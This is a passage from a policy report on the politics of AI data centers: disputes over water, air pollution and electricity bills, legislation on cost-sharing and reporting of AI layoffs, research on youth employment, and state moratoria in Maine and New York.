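Masley thinks 1.05 is still misleading, because 5.33 billion liters is the most Google would have been allowed to draw. He notes that Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same limit and used only about a fifth of it. Hao replies that there is no agreed way to discount such a maximum, and that companies sometimes ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48% more water at its data centers in Aragon, Spain. Hao corrected the sentence to say only that the site "could use" that much, which is accurate, but Masley's lower figure is probably closer to what the site would have used.

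The Dalles also shows that a small share of a permit can still be a lot of water. Google used 355 million gallons there in 2021, about a quarter of the city's supply, and paid for the city's lawsuit to keep the figure secret, according to Fortune (2026). Residents were not necessarily worse off. According to Masley's *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, the city estimated that a major upgrade of its water system would have raised household bills by 23% without Google's tax payments. With them, bills rose by 7.3%.

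Another dispute is about Beverly and Jeff Morris of Newton County, Georgia. Tan reported in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (*New York Times*, July 2025) that the couple began having trouble with their private well after Meta started building nearby in 2018. Sediment clogged their pipes and ruined their appliances. The data center doesn't draw on groundwater, and the couple suspected the construction work, but many readers took the headline to mean that the data center had used up their water. Masley agrees that Meta wronged them, but says any large building site could have done the same. The Morrises and three other families have since sued, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (2026) reports. Meta calls the suit baseless and cites a study it commissioned, which found that groundwater flows away from their homes.

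Estimates of Meta's share of the county's water also conflict. The head of the county water authority told Tan it was about 10%, while WSB-TV later put it at about 2%, or 102,000 gallons a day. But nine more companies had applied to build data centers in the county, and some wanted as much as 6 million gallons a day, more than the whole county was using.

National totals hide local water problems like Tucson's. Masley calculates that all American data centers, including those not used for AI, consumed about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Even in the Phoenix area, Grist reports, a worst-case estimate of data centers' water use is less than half a percent of the region's total. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water use is not a nationwide crisis but will be "a big problem" in places that are already short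 of it. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when lawns and crops do too, so a small utility can struggle in August even if the yearly average looks harmless.

Tucson fell between these extremes. It is in a desert, but the utility had enough reclaimed water to supply the project, so the strongest objection was about what the water was for. WIRED makes a similar point about the national argument. A burger takes more than 400 gallons of water to produce, and people who eat burgers without thinking about that may still believe AI isn't worth the water.

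### Air pollution in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, the main complaint was about air pollution. Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data center there in 2024 to train its Grok models. The grid could not supply enough power quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that form smog and irritate the lungs. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy industry around it. The Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* attributes respiratory problems to the turbines, though it is hard to trace illness to one source in such a polluted area. Even Masley calls Memphis one of the biggest real problems that any recent data center has caused.

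In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue xAI for running turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. It wanted the company to stop using the turbines until it had permits and proper pollution controls. The Tucson coalition asked the city to refuse the annexation and later tried to keep the project out of the county. Neither campaign made demands about what AI models could do.

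The Memphis dispute still had more to do with frontier AI than Tucson's did, because shutting down the turbines might have slowed xAI's training. Instead, the county health department approved 15 turbines in early July, and xAI released Grok 4 a week later.

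## Electricity bills: Georgia's utility commission election, November 2025

On November 4, 2025, Georgia voters elected two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, to the state's Public Service Commission. Its five members decide what Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility, may charge and which power plants it may build. Electricity was the central issue in the campaign, whereas it had been a side issue in Tucson.

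Both Democrats beat Republican incumbents by more than 25 points, with about 63% of the vote each. In the final count, Alicia Johnson received 980,471 votes to Tim Echols's 582,400, and Hubbard received 982,158 to Fitz Johnson's 578,475 (Georgia Secretary of State, *Contest Results Comparison*, 2025). Democrats had not won a statewide race for a state office in Georgia since 2006 (Amy, *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents*, 2025).

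### Six rate increases in two years

The two incumbents had voted for six rate increases in two years. Together these raised bills by 33%, or about $500 a year for the average household, according to PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners*. Hubbard, a clean energy advocate, campaigned on those bills and warned that households would pay for power plants that data centers needed. Johnson also wants data centers to pay their own costs. WSB-TV reported that the state may have to nearly double its power production within a decade to meet demand from data centers.

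Data centers had little to do with the increases Georgians were already paying, though. Much of the money went to fuel, after natural gas prices jumped in 2022, and to two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle, which opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion in total. Data centers mattered mainly as a reason to expect more increases. Political observers quoted in Bisnow's *Data centers may have partially influenced Democrat PSC wins* thought data centers had probably played a role in the Democrats' wins.

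Other factors also helped the Democrats. A voting rights lawsuit had held up commission elections since 2020, so voters had years of frustration to act on. Democrats also did well elsewhere in the country that night, and city elections brought out voters in Atlanta, where the party is strong. Only 1.58 million people voted, less than a third of Georgia's turnout in the 2024 presidential election. The vote totals don't show how much each factor mattered, but a 25-point margin in a closely divided state suggests that many Republicans stayed home or switched sides.

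The winners had little power at first, because Republicans still held three of the five seats. In December, before Johnson and Hubbard took office, the old commission unanimously allowed Georgia Power to add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, most of it for data centers. The commission's own staff had warned that the expansion could add $20 or more a month to a typical household's bill. Georgia Power promised that, for three years from 2029, its large customers would make that bill at least $8.50 a month lower than it would otherwise be.

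The election did not affect frontier AI. Eight days later, Microsoft announced a data center near Atlanta designed to work with another in Wisconsin to train frontier models.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

A regulated utility like Georgia Power charges rates that cover its yearly spending on plants, lines, fuel and staff, plus the profit its regulators allow. Fuel costs rise with every kilowatt-hour it sells, but the cost of plants and lines is mostly fixed. A new customer therefore lowers other people's bills if it pays more toward the fixed costs than it adds to them, and raises those bills if it pays less.

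Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year to its existing customers, and a new data center will use another 2 billion, or about 230 megawatts around the clock. The data center pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Of that, 4 cents covers fuel and 3 cents, or $60 million a year, goes toward fixed costs.

If the utility already has enough power plants and needs only some new lines, costing $20 million a year, it has $40 million left over. Spreading that over the existing customers' 10 billion kilowatt-hours cuts their rate by 0.4 cents. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month saves $4 a month.

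If the utility has to build a gas plant as well, and the plant and lines cost $120 million a year, the data center's payments fall $60 million short. The other customers' rate rises by 0.6 cents, and the same household pays $6 more a month. If the data center then closes after five years, its payments stop but the plant and lines still cost $120 million a year, which utilities call a stranded cost. The household then pays $12 a month more than before the data center came, until the utility finds another buyer for the power or finishes paying for the plant.

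Where utilities buy their power in a market, a data center can also raise the price for everyone. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. All the winning plants receive the same price, which depends on the most expensive plant that PJM needs. Suppose PJM needs 100 megawatts and can buy them for $30 each per day, or $3,000 in total. If a data center adds 5 megawatts of demand and the next plant's bid is $100 per megawatt, PJM pays $100 for all 105 megawatts, or $10,500. The data center's share is $500, so everyone else pays $10,000 instead of $3,000. This happens even if the data center pays for every wire and transformer it needs.

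### What the evidence shows

Through 2024, growing demand seems to have held prices down. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024. In North Dakota, demand rose by nearly 40%, partly because of data centers, and the price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, demand rose by 14% and the price fell by about 1 cent.

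This comparison between states can't establish cause, since companies may choose to build where power is cheap. A state's average price also falls whenever more of its electricity goes to big customers on low rates, even if no household pays less. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that data centers had already driven up bills across the country. Wiser and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to other causes, such as wildfires, storms, natural gas prices and the replacement of old poles and wires.

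The PJM auctions support a different conclusion about the years since. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets for abuses, reran each auction without the data centers already operating or those PJM expected, and left everything else the same. The difference in cost is its estimate of what data centers added.

| Year of delivery (from June) | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Share the monitor attributes to data centers |
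|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | $2.2 billion | not estimated |
| 2025–26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026–27 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027–28 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |

The estimate holds everything else constant. Without the data centers, prices would have been lower and some old plants might have closed, which would have pushed prices back up. PJM had also become stricter about how much it counts on each type of plant to run in an emergency, which raised prices in the first of the three auctions. And part of the $23.1 billion pays for data centers that existed only in forecasts. But even half that would be a large transfer from households and businesses to power plant owners, and the estimate is the best evidence that data centers have raised bills on a regional scale.

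State regulators have found both effects. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in December 2024 that data centers had so far covered the cost of serving them, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. In Arkansas, the utility Entergy is building a $1.6 billion solar and battery project largely for a Google data center. The state commission's staff said in October 2026 that the way the two companies accounted for Google's payments would cost customers about $308 million more than the alternative, according to TXK Today's *Hickey joins nine senators on bill to repeal Arkansas utility law*. Entergy disputes this. It has also been charging customers for the project and two gas plants during construction. Entergy puts the charge at about $5.77 a month for a typical household, but one farmer told legislators that it had cost her $25,000 in three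 months. One state senator who had voted for the law that permits the charge apologized, and ten senators, eight of them Republicans, have sponsored a bill to repeal it.

### The 267% figure

A Bloomberg News analysis in September 2025 found that wholesale electricity near large clusters of data centers cost as much as 267% more in a single month than it had five years earlier. This is the number people quote most often about data centers and electricity, but they usually give it as the amount by which data centers have raised household bills.

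The 267% increase is an extreme, not an average, and it applies to the wholesale price, which is what utilities and traders pay for power at one point on the grid. Households also pay for wires, meters and staff, and most utilities buy power at many points, often at prices fixed in advance. If a household pays 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 5 cents for wholesale power, a 267% increase in the wholesale price would raise its rate by about 83%, and only if the utility bought all its power at that point and the price stayed that high. The comparison also starts in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed wholesale prices unusually low.

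The average American household's price per kilowatt-hour rose about 30% between 2020 and 2025, slightly more than prices in general. Bloomberg's analysis supports the narrower claim that wholesale prices rose more often near data centers than elsewhere. That fits the PJM results, though data centers also cluster where the grid was already crowded.

### Making data centers pay

The most common remedy is a separate set of rates and contract terms for very large users, known as a large-load tariff. One of the strictest is in Ohio, where regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centers there must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, so they bear most of the risk of stranded costs. Requests for power in AEP Ohio's territory fell from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000 afterwards. Many of the withdrawn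 requests were probably speculative, and a utility that had built for all of them would have spent a lot of money on capacity that nobody used.

In January 2025, Georgia adopted its own rule letting Georgia Power set special terms for customers above 100 megawatts. The dispute over the December expansion was partly about whether those terms are strict enough. Federal regulators have pushed in the same direction. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for large users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes their proposals, which vary by region and involve upfront deposits, contracts that recover the cost of upgrades, and cheaper service for users who agree to cut back when the grid is short of power.

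Companies have also made promises about electricity costs. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic went further in February and offered to cover market price increases caused by its demand, the problem seen in PJM. In March, President Trump launched the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and companies that sign it promise to build or buy their own power supply. The White House says hundreds of utilities, dozens of data center operators and the major AI companies have signed. Regulators cannot enforce these pledges, so a company that breaks one risks only embarrassment.

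### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In Congress, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican in a tight race, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act to write part of the pledge into law. It passed its House committee 52 to 0 in July 2026 and the full House 417 to 3 on September 16. The bill required states only to consider a standard that would make new data centers of at least 100 megawatts pay the full added cost of serving them, and states could reject it (ConsumerAffairs, *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*). Analysts quoted in Howland (2026), *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, expected the bill to "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

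The Senate blocked the bill on September 30. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), 57 senators voted to take it up, three short of the 60 needed. Republican leader John Thune accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and wanted a mandatory rule. The bill has not advanced since, and its leading sponsors in both chambers, Evans and Jon Husted of Ohio, lost their seats in November.

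Schumer got his mandatory rule two months later in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much larger law on permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, and Trump signed it on December 3. According to PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026), utilities may no longer charge other customers for any of the added cost of serving a data center, and a data center that leaves early still owes that cost. States may charge data centers more than the added cost and use the difference to cut other customers' bills. In the version before Congress in early November, the protection for other customers covered only data centers that connect after the law takes effect, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026).

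Much depends on how regulators calculate added cost, meaning whatever the utility would not have spent without the data center. If a utility replaces a worn-out transformer with a larger one, regulators have to decide how much of the price the data center owes. Deciding how much one data center raised an auction price across 13 states will be even harder.

Supporters of the law expect modest savings. Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator who co-wrote it, cites two forecasts in Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). In one, data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over the next ten years, $35 billion more than they otherwise would. In the other, the whole law would save households $50 to $78 a year by 2040, while Georgia's bills rose by more than six times that amount in two years.

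### After the bills

AI companies can easily afford the full cost of their electricity. A one-gigawatt data center costs roughly $50 billion to build, most of it for chips. Electricity to run it all year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $610 million, so even a 20% surcharge would add only about $120 million a year. That may help explain why the major AI companies were willing to sign the White House pledge. A requirement to bring new power supply could delay a project more than the added cost would, but xAI's turbines in Memphis show how quickly a company will find its own power when the grid can't provide it.

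The new law may even speed up data center construction by shortening environmental reviews, limiting who can sue to stop a project, and restricting what courts can do. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centers, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). The major AI companies avoided taking a public position on the law. In effect, Congress addressed the complaint about electricity bills but made it harder for communities to act on their other complaints.

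Some opponents will probably drop out once they believe someone else is paying for the power. That would help the companies, because electricity bills are the grievance that reaches people who live nowhere near a data center. But in Tucson, after Beale had dealt with most of the water problem, opponents turned to electricity and zoning. In November 2026, before the law passed, voters in dozens of towns restricted data centers, some by capping their power demand.

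Politicians who wanted a tougher bill also kept pushing. Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that supports a national moratorium on new data centers, dismissed the House bill, saying "This is not it", according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy and technology, called for such a moratorium on the day of a vote on the bill. He said Americans were furious about what AI means for their communities, their jobs "or even for their lives", according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Pallone voted for the bill anyway, and is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

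## Job losses: the Hawley and Warner bill to count AI layoffs

On November 5, 2025, the day after Georgia's election, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report how many people they lay off because of AI. Hawley had opposed the ban on state AI laws that summer, and Warner is a Democrat from Virginia. Their *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would give the government a count it didn't have, but it would not stop companies from replacing workers.

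### What employers would have to report

The bill covers every publicly traded company and every federal agency, and the Labor Department would decide which private companies to add. Each quarter, an employer would report:

- how many people it laid off because AI had taken over their work
- how many people it hired because it had adopted AI
- how many recently occupied positions it decided not to fill because of AI
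- how many people it was retraining because of AI

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

A layoff counts only if it is "substantially due" to AI, and the bill does not define that phrase. Suppose a company buys AI customer service software, loses a big client, and closes a call center with 500 workers. It could honestly report 500 AI layoffs or none. The bill also sets no penalty for an inaccurate report. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which compares six jobs bills, asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. New York added a similar question to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and hardly any employers answered yes in the first months.

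The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labor and had not advanced by June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. A House version followed in July, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass.

Two other senators, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, back a bill that would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Warner also sponsors a bill with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, under which companies could choose whether to share data on how people use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Warner-Budd bill, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's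 *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*.

### How Sanders reached nearly 100 million

A month before Hawley and Warner introduced their bill, Bernie Sanders published a much more alarming forecast. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) said AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. It was written by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where Sanders is the senior member for the Democrats.

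The staff used a federal database that breaks occupations down into tasks, which gave them 15,638 tasks for 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether technology could automate each task within ten years. The model could answer no, yes with a human involved, partly, or fully. The staff combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They then converted the score into a percentage of workers replaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

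For example, an occupation might have 100,000 workers, two core tasks and one supplemental task. Suppose GPT-4.1 rates one core task fully automatable, the other partly automatable, and the supplemental task not automatable at all. If "fully" counts as 1 and "partly" as one half, the score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5, or 60%. The method then predicts 60,000 lost jobs.

The weakest step in the staff's method is the one from tasks to jobs. In the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis objected that the staff seemed to assume that if machines could do 60% of a job's tasks, 60% of the workers would lose their jobs. The staff's figures include 1.3 million registered nurses, 40% of all registered nurses. But if AI took over the paperwork that fills 40% of a nurse's day, a hospital short of nurses would probably have each one see more patients. The method also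 ignores what automation would cost, whether the law would allow it, and what new jobs might appear, and GPT-4.1 had no special knowledge of any of these.

Some of the other criticism was weaker. AEI, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Americans leave 480 to 720 million jobs in a normal decade, so 100 million would be at most about a fifth of the usual turnover. But most of those people quit or soon find similar work, which they could not do if the work itself had disappeared. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, made a similar argument about a Goldman Sachs forecast that the staff had cited. The LPE Project, on the left, complained that Sanders was repeating the industry's hype.

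The staff called their result "one potential future" and admitted that nobody knows what will happen. Their number is best read as a rough upper limit on what machines might be able to do, and it is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs.

### Unions, taxes and benefits

Sanders's staff proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on automation, and a rule that large companies give workers 20% of their stock and 45% of their board seats. They also wanted employers to report when a layoff is due to automation, which is close to what Hawley wants.

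Unions have mostly fought over particular workplaces. The same document lists contracts in which dockworkers won protection against automation, and an agreement at the Microsoft subsidiary ZeniMax that commits the company to using AI to assist video game testers without harming them. Actors won limits on using their performances in commercials to train AI, but that contract binds advertisers, not AI companies. In California, the Teamsters persuaded the legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

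The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers also support a bill that Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in September 2026. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* describes a federal trust fund for workers, which the companies that benefit most from AI would pay for. In August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed taxing tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process, at a rate that would rise with unemployment. In October, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

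### What the labor data show

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns workers early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They also adjusted for changes at each company, so that job cuts at a struggling employer would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the least exposed. Employment of more experienced workers held steady.

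An August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers each group had in 2022, the exposed occupations now have 89, which is 19% less than the 110 in the others. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs such as nursing and construction. Companies mostly hired fewer beginners and did not lay off many people. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lead researcher, worries about a labor market that is "quietly closing the on-ramp" for the young.

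The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology companies or allow for remote work and rising interest rates, according to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026). But it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their findings as patterns and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Several other studies point toward a smaller effect, or none:

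- Bharat Chandar, one of the three Stanford researchers, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment.
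- *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues, as its title suggests, that the trouble started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.
- The European Central Bank and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and mismatched skills, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

These results are compatible with the Stanford findings, because young people in exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that even a large drop in their employment would barely change the national total. The evidence points to a decline in hiring of beginners for some office jobs and no general loss of jobs so far. AI is responsible for an unknown share of the hiring decline.

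The official figures for November 2026 also show no wave of unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The rate fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Spending on AI has created jobs in factories and construction.

Job losses look more dramatic in companies' own announcements. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times October's number, and for 142,393 since January, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Consumer products makers and insurers now cite AI too.

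These figures cover planned layoffs. American employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts they blamed on AI this year were less than 1% of the total. Employers also supply the reasons themselves, and a company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. The Hawley and Warner bill might reverse that incentive, since a company that boasts to investors about replacing workers may not want to report it to the Labor Department. The bill would also miss much of what the Stanford researchers found. It counts a job that a company leaves empty after someone quits, but not a job for a new graduate that the company never creates.

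### Fear of losing work, and who encourages it

Far more people fear job losses from AI than have lost jobs to it. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. That autumn, 59% of 18- to 29-year-olds said in the Harvard Youth Poll that AI threatened their job prospects.

Young people are also more pessimistic about AI in general. Khurana (2026), in *AI Needs to Help Young Workers*, cites Pew figures showing that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those over 50. Khurana, writing in a conservative outlet, says hostility to AI is growing among young people in both parties. Among all adults, Democrats were more worried than Republicans by the autumn of 2026, though those polls were not specifically about jobs.

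Much of the fear comes from the industry itself. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Sanders's staff quoted him, along with Elon Musk's prediction that "probably none of us will have a job". Hawley used the same unemployment range to support the bill in the press release from Senator Mark Warner (2025), but attributed it to unnamed "experts".

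Amodei may well have meant his forecast as a warning, but other companies advertise the same prospect as a benefit. The startup Artisan ran ads telling companies to "stop hiring humans", and Mechanize, which wants to automate work, described its potential market as "absurdly large". It is hard to reassure people about their jobs while telling investors that the market is the wages companies now pay workers. Amodei's forecast could still come true by 2030, but unemployment has changed little in the first year and a half.

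Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks that a two-point rise in unemployment that people blame on AI would bring a real populist backlash. In a workforce of about 170 million, that would put 3.4 million more people out of work, 24 times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI this year. But many people would probably also blame AI for a recession caused by high interest rates, since its makers had told them to expect mass unemployment. An official quarterly count of AI layoffs would help people assign blame more accurately only if employers answered honestly.

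### The "permanent underclass"

By 2025, people in San Francisco's technology industry were talking, half-jokingly, about escaping the "permanent underclass". The idea is that AI will eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. If software can do an accountant's job for $5,000 a year, employers have little reason to pay a human accountant more. Income would then go to whoever owns the computers, land and companies. Anyone without such property could no longer earn enough to buy it, and neither could their children.

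For an underclass to form, AI would have to beat people at almost everything, including physical work and jobs where customers want a human. If some work remained for people, demand for it might raise wages. Governments could also tax AI's owners and share out the money. People who worry about an underclass reply that workers win such concessions partly because they can strike, and strikes are useless when nobody needs the labor. Khurana notes that labor's share of national income is the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling long before ChatGPT.

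This fear is closer to the concerns behind frontier safety rules than ordinary fear of layoffs, because it depends on AI becoming far more capable. Someone who holds it would see little point in retraining and have good reason to want AI development slowed. Sanders's staff came close to this position when they warned that software engineers were creating their own replacements, "who in turn could create their own replacements". By 2026, Sanders was proposing to halt data center construction and ban superintelligence.

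### Which job policies would affect frontier AI

| Policy | Main supporters | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Count AI layoffs | Hawley, Warner | None directly |
| Trust fund for workers | Kelly, Teamsters | Little, unless the tax is very high |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Wyden | None |
| Limits on automation in contracts | Unions | Restrict use in some workplaces |
| Token tax that rises with unemployment | Casar | Less revenue to pay for new models |
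| End fast tax write-offs for equipment | Sanders | Slightly more expensive data centers |
| Workers on company boards | Sanders | Unclear |

Ending the write-offs would affect frontier companies most directly because they spend so much on chips. At a 21% tax rate, writing off a $50 billion data center in its first year saves the owner $10.5 billion immediately. Spreading the deduction over five years saves $2.1 billion a year, which would be worth about $9.1 billion today if the company could earn 8% on its money. Losing the tax break would therefore add about $1.4 billion, or 3%, to the cost of the data center, which would probably not stop anyone from building it.

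Casar's tax could do more because it would rise with unemployment. But with unemployment at 4%, most of its effect lies in the future, and it would apply to harmless customer service bots as well as models that could help someone make a pathogen.

Putting workers on boards could matter because it would give seats to employees of AI companies, some of whom are among the industry's most worried critics. Sanders's staff did not discuss this effect. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But employees often own stock, so they might vote for growth.

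A trust fund could work against frontier safety rules. If retraining programs and benefits depended on taxes from AI companies, the unions and workers receiving the money would have a reason to want those companies to keep growing.

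## Moratoria in Maine, New York and Congress, and whether they slow AI

In October 2025, Bernie Sanders's staff proposed taxing automation and giving workers a share of its profits. By December, Sanders was calling for a national halt to data center construction. Over the next eight months, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, New York's governor ordered one, and the Republican governor of Texas stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's main grid. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed pauses by March 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Keegan's *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill*.

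The four measures have very different terms:

| Measure | Size covered | Length | Main exemptions | What ends it | Condition on AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill (vetoed) | 20 megawatts or more | Until November 1, 2027 | None | The date | No |
| New York order (July 2026) | 50 megawatts or more | About a year, no fixed date | Medical, educational, manufacturing and some research sites; applications already complete | A state environmental study | No |
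| Texas grid pause (August 2026) | 75 megawatts or more | No fixed date | Sites with their own power or outside the main grid | A state audit | No |
| National bill (not passed) | Over 20 megawatts with high-power or liquid-cooled equipment; any size if used for AI at scale | No fixed date | None | New federal laws | Yes |

### Maine and New York

The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications for large data centers during the halt. In that time, a council of officials, utilities, and labor and environmental representatives would have studied electricity rates, the grid, water and land use, but its instructions did not cover what AI models can do.

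The bill passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because of one project, a $550 million data center on the site of a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and local officials badly wanted a replacement. In a veto letter published by the Maine Governor's Office (2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. On April 29, the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the 92 required, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Mills did sign a separate bill that bars data centers from state business tax incentives, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

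New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on June 4, 2026, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order on July 14. A member of her staff called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The bill was still awaiting her decision in early September, according to Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ expected a veto by the end of the year, in *Governor Hochul Signs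 First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*

Hochul's order pauses only environmental permits that the state has discretion to refuse. Towns can still issue their own permits, and projects that need none of the paused permits can go ahead. Asked about a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, a Hochul aide said only that the administration expected the order to affect projects that still need such permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The study required before the pause ends will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). It will not cover AI models, which New York handles separately through the RAISE Act. A new state office will oversee frontier developers when the act takes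 effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York Governor's Office's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

### Texas

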